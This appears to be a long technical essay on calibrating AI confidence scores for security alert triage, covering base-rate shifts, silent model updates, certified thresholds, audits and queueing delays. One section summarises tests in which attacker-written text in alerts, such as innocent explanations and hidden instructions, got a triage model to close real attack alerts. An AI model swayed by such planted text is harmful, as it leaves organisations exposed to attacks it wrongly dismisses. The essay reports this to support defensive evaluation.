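Khanna and colleagues describe Opus's leaning towards "benign" as a systematic bias. But a model with a low prior for attacks, which are rare in many queues, would behave in much the same way on a sample where 61% of the cases were malicious. Without Opus's probabilities, we can't tell how much of the leaning came from such a prior.

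Iqbal and colleagues use a substitute they call the implicit prior, which is the average of the model's predictions over a separate development set. The set needs no labels for this purpose. The average probability for a class equals the share of cases in that class if the model is calibrated, but otherwise it includes the model's bias. On a set of financial news sentences, Jev's average probability for "neutral" was 41.0%, although 59.5% of the sentences were neutral.

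Starting from the true share made the correction worse. On shifted versions of the financial news, Jev's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.107 without a correction, 0.089 after EM with the implicit prior and 0.172 after EM with the true prior. A correction for changing base rates has to start from the rate that the model's scores imply, even if that rate is wrong, because otherwise it counts the model's permanent bias as a change in the stream. A wrong starting probability also distorted the human-rights predictions discussed earlier.

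Another approach measures a model's preference for certain answers and removes it. *BayesPath* (2026), on agents that diagnose tissue images, cites work in which researchers did this without labels. Iqbal and colleagues tried a version that divides each probability by the one the model gives for an empty input such as "N/A". On the financial news, this raised Jev's ECE from 0.107 to 0.472. A model's answer to an empty input may be a poor measure of its bias on real ones.

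### What happened when the base rates moved

The main experiment by Iqbal and colleagues, from October 2026, tested whether changes in base rates harm Jev more than a conventional trained classifier, DeBERTa, which is a smaller language model trained on each task's labels. They used five public datasets covering requests to digital assistants, financial news, hate speech and types of question. They resampled the test examples to change how common each class was, while keeping the mix of examples within each class similar.

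Moderate shifts in base rates harmed Jev's calibration only a little more than DeBERTa's. On 50 shifts chosen in advance, Jev's ECE grew significantly more than DeBERTa's only on the financial news, by 1.7 percentage points. Averaged over 2,000 shifts, the extra growth was at most one point on any dataset. A confidence threshold set to accept 80% of cases also worked nearly as well on average after the shifts. On the financial news, the error rate among the cases Jev accepted rose from 20.5% to 20.9%. Stronger shifts widened the gap between Jev and DeBERTa, but some of the other models did worse than Jev, including a simple trained classifier on two datasets.

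Jev's calibration before any shift was a bigger problem. On the hate speech data, it gave a confidence of at least 90% to 45.5% of the examples and was right about only 67.4% of those. The table shows its average ECE on shifted versions of that dataset:

| Correction | Needs labels | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 0.271 |
| EM with the implicit prior | No | 0.254 |
| Recalibration on labelled examples, then EM | Yes | 0.071 |

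EM alone helped clearly on the two datasets where Jev was worst calibrated, and had no significant effect on the other three. The labelled recalibration combined a temperature with a separate offset for each class. Most of its gain came from fixing errors Jev already made before the shift. Temperature scaling alone was less robust. Its ECE rose more under shift than that of the raw scores in 31 of 35 combinations of model and dataset.

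These mild results are compatible with the table for Opus, where the reliability of a "malicious" verdict fell from 96% to 14.5%, because the two measure different things. Iqbal and colleagues measure how well a model's confidence in its verdicts matches its accuracy across all verdicts, while the table covers only "malicious" ones. Consider a classifier that is right about 99% of attacks and 99% of harmless alerts, and always reports 99% confidence. It is right 99% of the time at any base rate, so its ECE is always zero. But half of its "malicious" verdicts are wrong if 1% of alerts are attacks, and 91% are wrong if 0.1% are.

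Confidence is much too high in the few "malicious" verdicts and slightly too low in the verdicts on harmless alerts. The harmless alerts hide the problem because there are so many of them. Iqbal and colleagues did not measure calibration separately for each class, but a triage team needs to because it acts differently on each kind of verdict.

The small average effect across many shifts also hides some large increases in error, which matter because a team experiences one shift at a time. A single shift raised the error rate among accepted verdicts by up to 22 points for Jev on hate speech and by up to 35 points for Qwen3.5-4B on the financial news.

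### Correcting wildfire forecasts

*AI4Fire* (Zhao, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested the prior correction on probabilities that language models state in writing. For 386 combinations of place and date, six models read weather and other data and gave the probability that a wildfire of at least 30 hectares would start that day. The sample came from a dataset that keeps only some of the days without fires, so fires started in 33.9% of the cases, which the prompt did not mention.

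The four commercial models gave probabilities that were much too low for the sample. GPT-6 Astra put 355 of the 386 cases at 10% or less, and 29% of those burned. A forecast based only on the calendar month had an ECE of 0.037, better than any of the models.

Zhao and colleagues then multiplied all of a model's odds by one constant, chosen so that its average probability became 33.9%. For Claude Opus 5 the constant was about 5.7, which turns a stated 10% into 39%. In a separate run, they left the probabilities alone and added a line to the prompt giving the base rate. These are the results when the models received no other help:

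| Model | Average stated probability | ECE as stated | ECE after correcting the odds | ECE with the base rate in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18.7% | 0.154 | 0.055 | 0.068 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 11.7% | 0.222 | 0.067 | 0.087 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19.5% | 0.169 | 0.097 | 0.148 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6.0% | 0.279 | 0.054 | 0.025 |
| Qwen3-VL | 59.8% | 0.326 | 0.087 | 0.305 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 20.0% | 0.218 | 0.197 | 0.131 |

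A single constant removed most of the calibration error for three of the commercial models and for Qwen. After the correction, Claude Opus 5 also had a better Brier score than the calendar forecast (0.161 against 0.183). Its scores contained useful information about which places would burn, but on the wrong scale. The correction helped Llama little, and it raised Llama's ECE from 0.226 to 0.253 when the model also received monthly fire statistics. A single constant could not correct Llama's errors because they did not come from a simple shift.

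The commercial models may have stated low probabilities because large fires are rare in nature. If so, their forecasts might be reasonable for an ordinary day and wrong only for this sample, but Zhao and colleagues do not establish the cause. The sample also partly breaks the assumption behind the correction. The dataset's makers chose fire-free days from places more than 62 kilometres from any ignition, so those days were not typical. The correction also used the sample's true fire rate, which a forecaster would have to estimate.

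### Whether models use a base rate they are given

For the commercial models, stating in the prompt that 33.9% of the cases had fires worked about as well as the correction. GPT-6 Astra's average probability rose from 6.0% to 31.6%. Qwen's average barely changed, going from 59.8% to 61.0%, which is a plain case of the base-rate fallacy. Llama's average moved to 36.7%, close to the actual rate, but it then predicted a fire in 68% of cases.

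Other research suggests that models combine base rates and evidence poorly, although much of it concerns older models. *BASIL* (2025) cites a study in which language models departed from Bayes' rule more than people did when updating their beliefs. *BayesPath* cites research showing that models stop updating too early when they receive evidence one piece at a time.

*CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5 judgment problems with and without a feature that tends to mislead people. The misleading feature moved the models' answers by an average of 2.7 to 7.7 points on a 100-point scale. Prompts designed to counter the bias made these judgments slightly less accurate. But the problems covered base-rate neglect and three other biases, such as the sunk-cost fallacy, and the main results don't separate them. The results are therefore a reason to distrust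 a general instruction like "remember to consider base rates", but only weak evidence of how much models neglect base rates.

Software can apply Bayes' rule exactly, so it seems safer to leave the arithmetic to software and use the model to assess the evidence. The wildfire test also used a base rate of 33.9%, and a model that handles that rate well might not handle 0.1%. If a team puts the base rate in the prompt but keeps using a constant fitted to the old prompt, it will count the base rate twice.

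### Telling 0.1% from 2%

When attacks are rare, most decisions concern very small probabilities. Suppose a queue of 10,000 alerts contains 9,000 with a 0.1% chance of being an attack and 1,000 with a 2% chance. On average, 29 of the alerts are attacks, 20 of them in the smaller group. If analysts have time for 1,000 alerts and the scores separate the two groups, they will find about 20 attacks. If every alert has the same score of 0.29%, they have to pick at random and will find about three.

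ECE barely reflects the difference. Even if it compared each group with its own true rate, the uniform score's ECE would be only 0.0034. In practice it would be zero, because both groups would fall into the same bin, where the average is correct. Iqbal and colleagues use 15 equal-width bins, a common choice, and the top one runs from 93.3% to 100% confidence. An alert with a 0.1% chance of being an attack and one with a 6% chance both belong in that bin as "benign" verdicts.

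The Brier score isn't much better. If an alert turns out to be an attack, a score of 2% gets a penalty of 0.96 and a score of 0.1% gets 0.998. Log loss, the logarithmic penalty used in pre-training, separates them more clearly, with penalties of 3.9 and 6.9. Under log loss, a score of exactly zero for something that happens gets an infinite penalty.

*Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) shows how far ECE and log loss can diverge. Jev checked whether source texts supported a set of claims, and its ECE was 0.099, but ten wrong verdicts reported as certain accounted for 62% of its log loss. Jev rounds its probabilities, so a reported zero can mean anything below 0.5%, and the researchers had to replace it with a small number. Using 0.5% lowered the total log loss from 1.133 to 0.544, so the result depended largely on digits that Jev doesn't report.

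Jev never returned zero in the 2.4 million answers mentioned earlier, but in tests by Iqbal and colleagues it gave the correct option a probability of zero in 0.4–7% of cases, depending on the dataset. Prior correction cannot repair these cases, because zero odds stay zero whatever they are multiplied by. Language models that write out their confidence also return zeros. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated a zero chance of fire for 44 of the wildfire cases, six of which burned. According to *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), a model may also use only a few distinct values to express probabilities, which would leave large groups of alerts tied.

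The base rate built into a model's scores determines where rounding does the most harm. If the scores suit a balanced sample but the queue has a base rate of 1%, rounding does little harm at the low end, since every score up to 0.66 becomes less than 2% after correction. It does more harm at the top, where a reported 0.99 could stand for anything from 0.985 to 0.995, a range that becomes 40% to 67% after correction. If the scores already suit a rare-event queue, rounding near zero removes the digits needed to decide which alerts to close.

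More decimal places help only if they are accurate. Certifying a limit of 0.1% would take 2,995 closed alerts with no attacks among them, about twice as many as the earlier 0.2% limit requires.

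## Whether a threshold holds when conditions change

A team can check a threshold only on cases it has already seen. Corrected scores, trained judges and certified error limits depend on the next cases resembling those, and an evidence rule depends on the facts that ruled out past attacks also ruling out new ones. These conditions can fail within days, as when the closing tier of CrowdStrike's judge fell from 98.0% precision in validation to 90.8% the following week. Prior correction can repair a score when only the proportions of the classes change, but not when the cases within each class, the data recorded about them or the model itself changes.

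### New attacks and changed records

Canale trained a conventional malware classifier on three months of files and ran it on the next eleven. Its AUROC never fell below 0.9986, so a team that monitored only AUROC would not have noticed the following problems. The threshold meant to flag 0.1% of harmless files flagged 0.35% in one month and 0.62% in another. A company with 100,000 new harmless files would have had 620 false alarms in the worst month instead of 100. Families absent from the training data grew from 1.3% to 18% of a month's malware, and the classifier caught 70–96% of the malware from these families, compared with 97–99% from known families.

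Santillana (2026), in *VX-One*, found a larger effect in a public dataset of five days of network traffic. Classifiers trained and tested on random samples of the whole week had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.001 or less. When Santillana trained them on Monday to Thursday and tested them on Friday, the ECE was about 0.4 for every method. Port scans, in which an attacker probes a machine for open services, occurred only on Friday.

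A confidence threshold can work much worse on one dataset than on another. Santillana left one family of attacks at a time out of the training data and tested the classifier on that family. On average, it labelled 94.5% of these attacks as normal traffic, and even a confidence threshold of 0.99 made it abstain on only 17.8% of them. On a second dataset, the same threshold made it abstain on 97.3%. The averages are rough because two of the seven families in the first dataset had five test cases or fewer. Adding labelled examples of port scans to the training data raised the AUROC for detecting them from 0.426, which is worse than guessing, to 0.991.

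The records can also change while the cases stay the same. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, a study of hospital data, one hospital's data shifted when the number of orders for two blood tests changed. Two other hospitals switched to a more sensitive test for heart damage, and their data did not shift, so it is hard to guess which changes will matter. *Validation is not enough*, a paper on clinical AI after deployment, found that changes in workflow signaled worsening performance more consistently than changes in the patient population. A security team changes its workflow whenever it edits a detection rule or adds a field to its alerts.

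### Silent model updates

The model can change too. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines a silent update as an undisclosed change that materially affects how a deployed AI system behaves. The company may have replaced the model itself, or changed only its hidden instructions, its safety filters or the rules that route requests between models. All nine AI companies that Abraham and Bucknall checked offered dated or numbered versions, but only five documented a way to stay on a fixed one. None published enough information for an outsider to confirm that the model the company serves is the one it evaluated. General model names are especially unreliable. The name "deepseek-chat" has been available since May 2024, but DeepSeek has replaced the model behind it several times.

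*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheap way to detect such changes. Every hour for more than four months, the researchers sent the letter "x" to 189 online model services and recorded the probabilities of the first token in the reply. These probabilities fluctuate even when nothing has changed, so they compared averages over successive 24-hour periods and flagged only unusually large jumps. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per service per year. Almost all affected open models run by hosting companies, and none affected the 19 OpenAI services.

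At GPT-4.1's prices, a year of hourly checks costs 14 cents. But only 23% of the services that the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a large gateway to AI models, returned token probabilities. The check also doesn't reveal whether the change affects triage. To find out, a team can run a fixed set of old alerts again and count how many get a different outcome. *RADE* (2026) defines this share as

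D = probability that the old and new versions choose different outcomes for the same case

If 20 of 1,000 old alerts change from "escalate" to "close" or the reverse, D is 2%, and an analyst can inspect those 20. The team also needs to know how often outcomes differ between two runs of the same version. In the German triage study, output varied substantially for 23% of cases even without an update. *RADE* recommends also testing each update on fresh cases, since the old set contains no new kinds of attack.

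*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes gates that block an update until it passes such tests. A team can use these gates if it runs an open model itself or can stay on a fixed version. If the provider updates the model silently, the team can test the new version only after it has started closing alerts.

### Text written by an attacker

In security triage, the suspect writes part of the evidence, such as file names, commands and the text of emails. An attacker can therefore deliberately produce cases unlike any in the calibration sample.

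*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine language models that label a user's request or a chatbot's reply as safe or unsafe, using 12 public datasets. The classifiers tended to be overconfident, and even the best had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.144 on requests and 0.114 on replies. Calibration also varied widely across datasets. Llama-Guard had an ECE of 0.090 on one set of requests and 0.681 on another.

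The researchers then used adversarial requests, written to get past a chatbot's safety rules. A classifier called WildGuard still had an F1 of 0.928, but its ECE was 0.349. That F1 means at least 86% of the verdicts were right, so overconfidence can account for at most 0.14 of the ECE. The rest must come from correct verdicts with too little confidence. The usual correction for overconfidence, a temperature above 1, would make that underconfidence worse. A team therefore can't assume that adversarial text will make a classifier overconfident.

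Recalibration helped little. When Liu and colleagues fitted a temperature on one set of requests and applied it to all of them, each classifier's average ECE changed by at most 0.022. These classifiers are now old, but it is still difficult to fit a correction on one kind of text and use it on another.

Canale tested adversarial text in alert triage. Crude instructions to the model, hidden in the alert, rarely worked, but plausible innocent explanations worked better. In one test, a simulated attacker could see each verdict and try again, up to eight times. A small Gemini model eventually closed 56% of the attack alerts it wasn't already closing. Requiring a confidence of at least 0.9 and a low risk score from other software before closing an alert reduced this to 30%. Real attackers rarely see the verdict, so these figures are probably too pessimistic. But a stricter threshold doesn't remove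 the problem, and an error rate measured on ordinary alerts doesn't apply when an attacker is trying to raise it.

### Certified thresholds under ten kinds of shift

Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT-JEV*, tested whether certified thresholds survive a shift. They used two small open models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B, set up to return a probability for each option on a list. They trained each model three times, with different random seeds, on news topics, film reviews, reading questions and science exams. They then tested it in ten shifted environments:

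- Three had new subject matter: bank customers' messages with 77 possible labels, financial posts with 20, and general exam questions.
- Two were prior shifts, in which some news topics became up to 10 or 100 times as common as others.
- One was a set of customer requests, half of which fitted none of the named categories.
- Four changed the list of options by reordering it, rewording it, adding a near-duplicate or removing the right answer.

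The aim was an error rate of at most 10% among the cases the model answered. Saeed and colleagues counted one environment separately because the right option is missing there, so every answer is wrong. The other nine environments, with three training runs each, make 27 tests per model.

Their method replaces the model's top probability with a learned risk score. A logistic regression predicts whether an answer is wrong from the top probability, the gap between the top two options, the spread over all the options and the number of options. It learns from labelled cases in the original tasks and in two extra datasets that stand in for a shift. Learn-then-Test then certifies a threshold on other labelled cases from the same sources. The table compares this with two alternatives and one variant:

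| Rule | Qwen3-0.6B: tests over the limit | Qwen3-0.6B: cases answered | Qwen3-4B: tests over the limit | Qwen3-4B: cases answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability, certified threshold | 15 of 27 | 43.4% | 5 of 27 | 55.5% |
| Conformal sets with a single label | 14 of 27 | 53.6% | 9 of 27 | 73.8% |
| Learned risk score, certified threshold | 5 of 27 | 37.9% | 3 of 27 | 55.8% |
| Learned risk score, stricter of two thresholds | 3 of 27 | 35.0% | 2 of 27 | 52.0% |

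The learned score was barely better than the top probability at ranking right answers above wrong ones, but its threshold transferred better. Saeed and colleagues suggest this is because a given top probability means something different with two options than with 77, and the learned score accounts for the number of options. The conformal sets did badly because they guarantee conformal coverage, not the error rate among answered cases.

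The last row shows a rule that certifies one threshold on the original tasks and another on the stand-in datasets, then uses the stricter one everywhere. The researchers found this rule only after seeing the results, so it needs a fresh test. Their full system also measures how unfamiliar each input is and picks a threshold accordingly. It did no better than the plain learned score, with four and six tests over the limit.

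Some shifts made the confidence scores too unreliable for any threshold to work. On the bank messages and financial posts, even the most confident 5% of the smaller model's answers were wrong 30–60% of the time. When the right option was missing, the full system abstained on only about 40% of cases. A security team would face this problem if a new kind of incident matched none of its permitted verdicts.

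A certificate is valid only for cases exchangeable with the labelled sample, so it does not cover an unseen shift. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) found that certificates failed on new datasets, although continually adjusting the threshold helped when the change was gradual.

A certificate can cover a shift if the team knows what form the shift takes. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certify or Refuse*, assume that the mix of cases changes but that similar cases remain equally likely to produce errors. They can then give more weight to the kinds of labelled cases that have become more common. Their method must certify both an error limit and a minimum coverage, because a system could meet the error limit by abstaining on almost everything. In 1,024 simulated settings, it certified 583 when given the correct weights but only 8 when it had to estimate them,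 and refused the rest. None of its certificates was wrong. But a new attack technique that imitates normal activity breaks the assumption, because the kinds of alerts that used to be harmless may now be attacks.

### Detecting a shift without labels

Saeed and colleagues also tested alarms on streams of 400 cases, with a shift halfway through. An alarm based on how far each input lay from past inputs caught 97–98% of complete changes of subject, within about 12 cases. But neither this alarm nor any alarm based on confidence caught more than 1% of the prior shifts, because in a prior shift each case still resembles past inputs and the model's confidence stays the same.

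The only detector that worked on prior shifts compared the mix of predicted labels in the latest 50 cases with the usual mix, using a chi-squared statistic:

χ² = sum over labels of (observed count − expected count)² / expected count

Suppose a system usually labels 80% of alerts benign, 15% suspicious and 5% malicious. In 50 alerts, the expected counts are 40, 7.5 and 2.5. If the actual counts are 30, 10 and 10, the statistic is 2.5 + 0.8 + 22.5 = 25.8. The test raises an alarm if the statistic is higher than almost all values from normal streams. It caught 95% of the full prior shifts with the smaller model and 99% with the larger one, after about 36 cases. It also gave false alarms on 6% and 10% of the unshifted streams, above the 5% target.

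Those shifts were large and the labels were common. Changes in rare labels are harder to detect. If a system normally calls 1% of alerts malicious, a window of 50 alerts has a 39% chance of containing at least one such verdict. Doubling the rate raises that chance to 64%, but one window is too little data to detect the difference. With 1,000 alerts, the expected count would rise from 10 to 20, which is much easier to notice, but the alerts take 20 times as long to collect.

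The test also misses new attacks that the model calls benign, as Santillana's classifier did with most unfamiliar attacks. If such attacks are rare, they hardly change the mix of verdicts. The lack of an alarm is therefore weak evidence that a threshold still holds, so the team needs people to check some of the closed cases.

### The cost of an audit

An audit needs the same minimum sample as Learn-then-Test. To rule out an error rate of p with 95% confidence when n random cases contain no errors, the chance of such a clean sample, (1 − p)^n, must be at most 5%, so

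n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

The last column of this table uses CrowdStrike's estimate of an hour per alert and a 40-hour week:

| Error rate to rule out | Cases needed if none is an error | Cases needed if one is an error | Analyst-weeks if none is an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 149 | 236 | 4 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 947 | 15 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 | 75 |

A system whose error rate is below the limit can still fail the smallest audit. If its true error rate is 1%, half the limit in the first row, a sample of 149 will contain no errors only 22% of the time. To pass reliably, a team needs a larger sample or a system with an error rate far below the limit.

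An audit must draw its cases at random from those the system closed, because any missed attacks are among them. It should also check whether another alert about the same attack stayed open. In Canale's most complete system, Gemini 4 closed 109 alerts that contained signs of an attack, but each of those attacks had another alert that reached an analyst.

A random sample can miss a problem confined to a small group. If a new detection rule produces 1% of the closed alerts, a sample of 149 has a 22% chance of containing none of them. The team should sample that rule's alerts separately.

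A team also needs a new sample after a change, because a sample measures the error rate only under the conditions in which it was collected. For example, 149 error-free cases from an old model don't establish an upper limit on the new model's error rate. At 50 audited cases a day, checking a 2% limit takes three days, but checking a 0.1% limit takes 60. The detection rules may change again in that time, so a team may never be able to finish an audit for a very strict limit.

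### When to recalibrate

The simplest policy is to retrain on a fixed schedule. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* simulated this for a conventional model that predicts which children will need admission. Going from weekly retraining to none raised the ECE from 0.031 to 0.052 and the calibration intercept, the average error in log-odds, from 0.034 to 0.321. By the usual definition, an intercept of 0.321 means the true odds are about 1.4 times the predicted odds, so a predicted 20% chance of admission is really about 26%.

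Updating more often or more thoroughly isn't always better. In *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*, Ma, Jia and Zhang found that when few recent outcomes were available, shifting all the scores by one constant was more reliable than refitting the whole model. Routine updates could also add random variation.

Recalibrating on a schedule is too slow for sudden changes. Suppose a system closes 1,000 alerts a day, and a new attack technique raises the share of attacks among them from 0.5% to 2.5%. The system then misses 20 more attacks a day. With monthly recalibration, the change goes uncorrected for 15 days on average, so the system misses about 300 more attacks in total.

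An alarm can shorten that delay. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* describes a hospital system that keeps calculating the ECE on recent cases with known outcomes. If the ECE stays outside a set tolerance, the system refits its isotonic regression without changing the underlying models. This takes little compute, but it depends on how quickly outcomes arrive, and it can't help if the model no longer ranks attacks above harmless alerts.

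A new threshold based on few cases can also be unsafe. Saeed and colleagues retrained their models on each new subject and certified a new threshold with 160 labelled cases. The smaller model then answered 44.5% of the customer requests, with an error rate of 4.5%. It answered only 1.2% of the financial posts, and 40% of those answers were wrong.

Switching to a stricter threshold as soon as an alarm sounded cut the share of streams over the 10% limit on general exam questions from 98% to 44% for the smaller model, but only from 100% to 84% for the larger one. On the customer requests, the smaller model's share rose from 20% to 38%, because it answered fewer cases under the stricter threshold and those cases were no safer.

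Sending cases to people is the only one of these responses that doesn't rely on the score, but it also takes the most work. If the system had been closing 800 alerts a day, full human review would add 800 hours of work a day, which few teams could provide. Sending only the affected alerts is more realistic. After a change to one detection rule, people can review that rule's alerts until a new audit sample passes. Before a planned model update, the team can run the new model alongside the old one and audit the alerts the new model would have closed, while the old model's verdicts remain in force.

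The three policies suit different changes. Scheduled recalibration works for slow drift, and an alarm works for sudden changes in the inputs or the mix of verdicts. Human review is best for changes the team makes itself, because the team knows when they happen and which alerts they affect. A new attack that the model labels benign with high confidence may trigger none of these, so the team also needs to keep auditing a random sample of closed alerts, even when nothing seems to have changed.

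## How miscalibration spreads through a queue shared with people

When a system closes some alerts and sends the rest to analysts, an error in its scores affects both groups. Suppose 10,000 alerts arrive in a day, 100 of them real attacks, and the system closes 8,500 and leaves 1,500 for people. If 0.1% of the closures are wrong, it misses 8.5 attacks. If the true figure is 0.5%, it misses 42.5, although 99.5% of its closures are still right. Even closing 8,500 alerts at random would be right 99% of the time, and would miss 85 attacks on average.

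The higher error rate also makes attacks rarer in the analysts' queue. They make up 6.1% of the escalated alerts if 0.1% of closures are wrong, and 3.8% if 0.5% are. Analysts have no direct way to notice, because finding 57 attacks instead of 91 could also mean that fewer attacks happened that day.

### Delay and backlog

A system can also escalate too much. Suppose the team can handle 1,500 cases a day. In the simplest queueing model, the average time from a case's arrival to the decision on it, in days, is

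average time = 1 / (capacity per day − arrivals per day)

With 1,350 escalations a day, the delay is 1/150 of a day, or about 10 minutes. With 1,450, it is 1/50 of a day, or about 29 minutes. The extra 100 cases are only 1% of the day's alerts, so a small error in scores near the threshold can triple the delay.

A backlog builds when escalations exceed 1,500 a day. At 1,600 a day, 700 cases are waiting after a week, and clearing them takes almost five days even if escalations fall back to 1,350 a day. Exactly 1,500 a day, the number left on the invented day, is also too many, because the team can't make up the time it loses when few cases arrive.

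The model assumes that cases arrive at random around the clock, at a steady average rate, and that a single server takes them in order of arrival, with exponentially distributed handling times. At a capacity of 1,500 cases a day, each case takes 58 seconds on average, so the server has to stand for a whole team. At CrowdStrike's estimate of an hour per alert, the same capacity would need 62 or 63 analysts working at any moment. Each case would then take at least an hour on average, but the wait before anyone opened it would still rise from about 3 minutes to about 20. Real alerts also come in bursts, for example when someone edits a detection rule badly, and bursts make the delays longer.

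Hospital data fit this pattern. Thompson, Fergus and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time*, studied software that moves chest scans with a suspected blood clot to the front of the radiologists' queue. After the hospital installed the software, the average time to a report for patients with a clot fell from 68.9 minutes to 46.7 during working hours. On nights, weekends and holidays it went from 44.8 to 42.0, a difference that could be due to chance. Scans reached the queue every 2.2 minutes in working hours and every 3.2 minutes outside them. With three radiologists and an average reading time of about six minutes, the team would be busy 94% of the time in working hours and 64% of the time outside them.

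This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes may have contributed, and the researchers excluded a third of the scans because the recorded times were impossible. But their queueing model predicted savings of 29.6 and 2.1 minutes, close to what they observed. It also predicted that a fourth radiologist would nearly eliminate the saving during working hours. *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (2023) likewise found that such software helps most when a department is busy and short of staff.

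### Why a threshold may have to follow staffing

The cost-based threshold uses a fixed cost for each false alarm, but in a busy queue each escalated case also delays the others. In the single-server model, when the team receives 1,350 cases a day, one more case adds a total of 96 minutes of delay across all cases. At 1,450 a day, it adds more than 14 hours.

Suppose a miss does 50 times as much harm as a false alarm when the team has time to spare. The threshold for sending an alert to an analyst is then just under 2%. If congestion triples the harm of a false alarm, the threshold rises to 3/53, or 5.7%. An alert with a 4% chance of being an attack would go to an analyst on a quiet afternoon but not on an overloaded night shift.

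Rather than close the alert at night, the system could leave it open at the back of the queue until more analysts arrive. Raising the threshold for sending alerts to analysts when they are busy also gives attackers a reason to flood the queue. *Calibrated Trust in AI for Security Operations* (2025), a conceptual paper without experiments, lists alert flooding among the ways to exhaust analysts. If a team has to raise its threshold every night, then by its own stated costs, it has too few night staff.

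### A priority score that is wrong for one group

Many teams sort the escalated cases by score instead of taking them in order of arrival. If all kinds of case take equally long to handle, this moves waiting time from high-scoring cases to low-scoring ones without reducing the average wait.

Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices*, give formulas for such queues. With two priority levels, equal handling times and no interruption of a case once someone has opened it, they reduce to

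high-priority wait = R / (1 − h)

low-priority wait = high-priority wait / (1 − u)

Here R is the average time until the server finishes the case in hand, h is the share of capacity that high-priority cases use, and u is the share that all cases use. Suppose 30% of the escalated alerts are high-priority. These are the waits in the queue above, not counting the time to handle the case itself:

| Escalations per day | Wait without priorities | High-priority wait | Low-priority wait |
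|---|---|---|---|
| 1,350 | 8.6 minutes | 1.2 minutes | 11.8 minutes |
| 1,450 | 27.8 minutes | 1.3 minutes | 39.2 minutes |

A low-priority case waits 10 times as long as a high-priority one when there are 1,350 escalations a day, and 30 times as long when there are 1,450. Assigning the wrong priority therefore does more harm when the team is busier.

Suppose the model learned mainly from Windows computers and underrates attacks on Linux servers. Those attacks go into the low-priority group and wait 11.8 minutes, instead of the 1.2 minutes they would wait with a correct score. They also wait longer than they would with no AI. A check of overall calibration can miss this. For example, if there are equal numbers of Windows and Linux alerts, 10% of each are attacks, and the model gives every Windows alert 15% and every Linux alert 5%, its average is right but the Linux alerts always come last.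 If escalations exceed capacity, people may never open the Linux alerts.

Mastrianni and colleagues, who work for the US Food and Drug Administration, simulated the problem for brain scans. One radiologist, busy 80% of the time, took 30 minutes per scan, and AI software flagged patients with a blocked artery in the brain. Patients with a subdural haemorrhage, a bleed which the software doesn't look for, waited longer. The extra wait was under 15 minutes at the setting that helped the artery patients most, but grew to about 50 minutes as false alarms increased. Adding a second AI tool removed this delay, but patients with another urgent kind of bleed, which neither tool looked for, still waited longer than they would have without AI. Even so, the artery patients gained more time on average than the subdural patients lost.

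A maximum waiting time limits the harm. *Smart Chest X-ray Worklist Prioritization using Artificial Intelligence* (2020) proposes moving any X-ray to the front once it has waited too long, so that a sick patient the AI marks as healthy doesn't stay at the end of the queue. In a badly overloaded queue, though, most cases would reach the limit, and the order would be much the same as without AI.

Moving a case up one queue may also achieve little if the next queue is full. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 93,326 X-rays in five English hospital trusts. On randomly chosen days, AI moved suspicious X-rays up the reporting queue. The median time to a report fell from 47 to 34 hours, but the median time to a CT scan was 53 days with or without AI priority. The time to a lung cancer diagnosis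 was 44 days with AI priority and 46 without, a difference that was not significant. The researchers think the hospitals lacked the capacity to report X-rays immediately and arrange the next tests.

### Missing labels on closed cases

A team can measure how long cases wait, but it gets no label for an alert that the system closes, so missed attacks are absent from the data it uses to recalibrate. If the team counted every closed alert on the invented day as benign, its records would show no missed attacks, whether the true number was 8.5 or 42.5.

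Recalibrating on such records can make the error worse. Suppose one detection rule raises 1,000 alerts a day, and 4% of them are attacks. The system closes 750 alerts, including 30 attacks, and analysts find the other 10 attacks among the 250 alerts they review. If the team counts the closed alerts as benign, it records 10 attacks in 1,000 alerts, or 1%. That is below a 2% threshold for review, so after a correction fitted to this rule's alerts, the system closes them all. Analysts then find no attacks from the rule, and the recorded rate falls to zero.

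Leaving the closed alerts out of the data gives the right answer here, because 4% of the reviewed alerts were attacks too. But a system normally escalates the alerts that score highest for malice, so the team can't learn from the reviewed alerts how often a low score is wrong. The team can find out by auditing a random sample of closed alerts and weighting each one by the number of closed alerts it represents. If the team audits one closed alert in 100, each audited alert has to count as 100 in the recalibration.

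Some missed cases come to light later, but often too late for the next recalibration. In the lung cancer trial, 33 patients had cancer although both the AI and the radiologist had called their X-ray normal. Their median wait for a diagnosis was 177 days, compared with 38 days when both had found something abnormal. Three months after the X-ray, about three-quarters of the 33 would still have counted as correct "normal" verdicts. Some of the 33 may have had nothing visible on the X-ray, and the figures exclude patients whose cancer emerged after the trial ended.

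*Calibrated Trust in AI for Security Operations* notes that security teams tend to label only the obvious incidents, and that attackers could stage harmless-looking outcomes to influence the labels. It advises against letting a system retrain itself without human checks. But human labels can also hide the AI's errors if analysts see its verdict and tend to agree with it.

### Reviewers who seldom see an attack

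People miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. Researchers have found this prevalence effect in airport baggage screening and radiology. An AI that wrongly closes alerts about real attacks makes such alerts rarer in the analysts' queue, so analysts may miss a larger share of those that remain.

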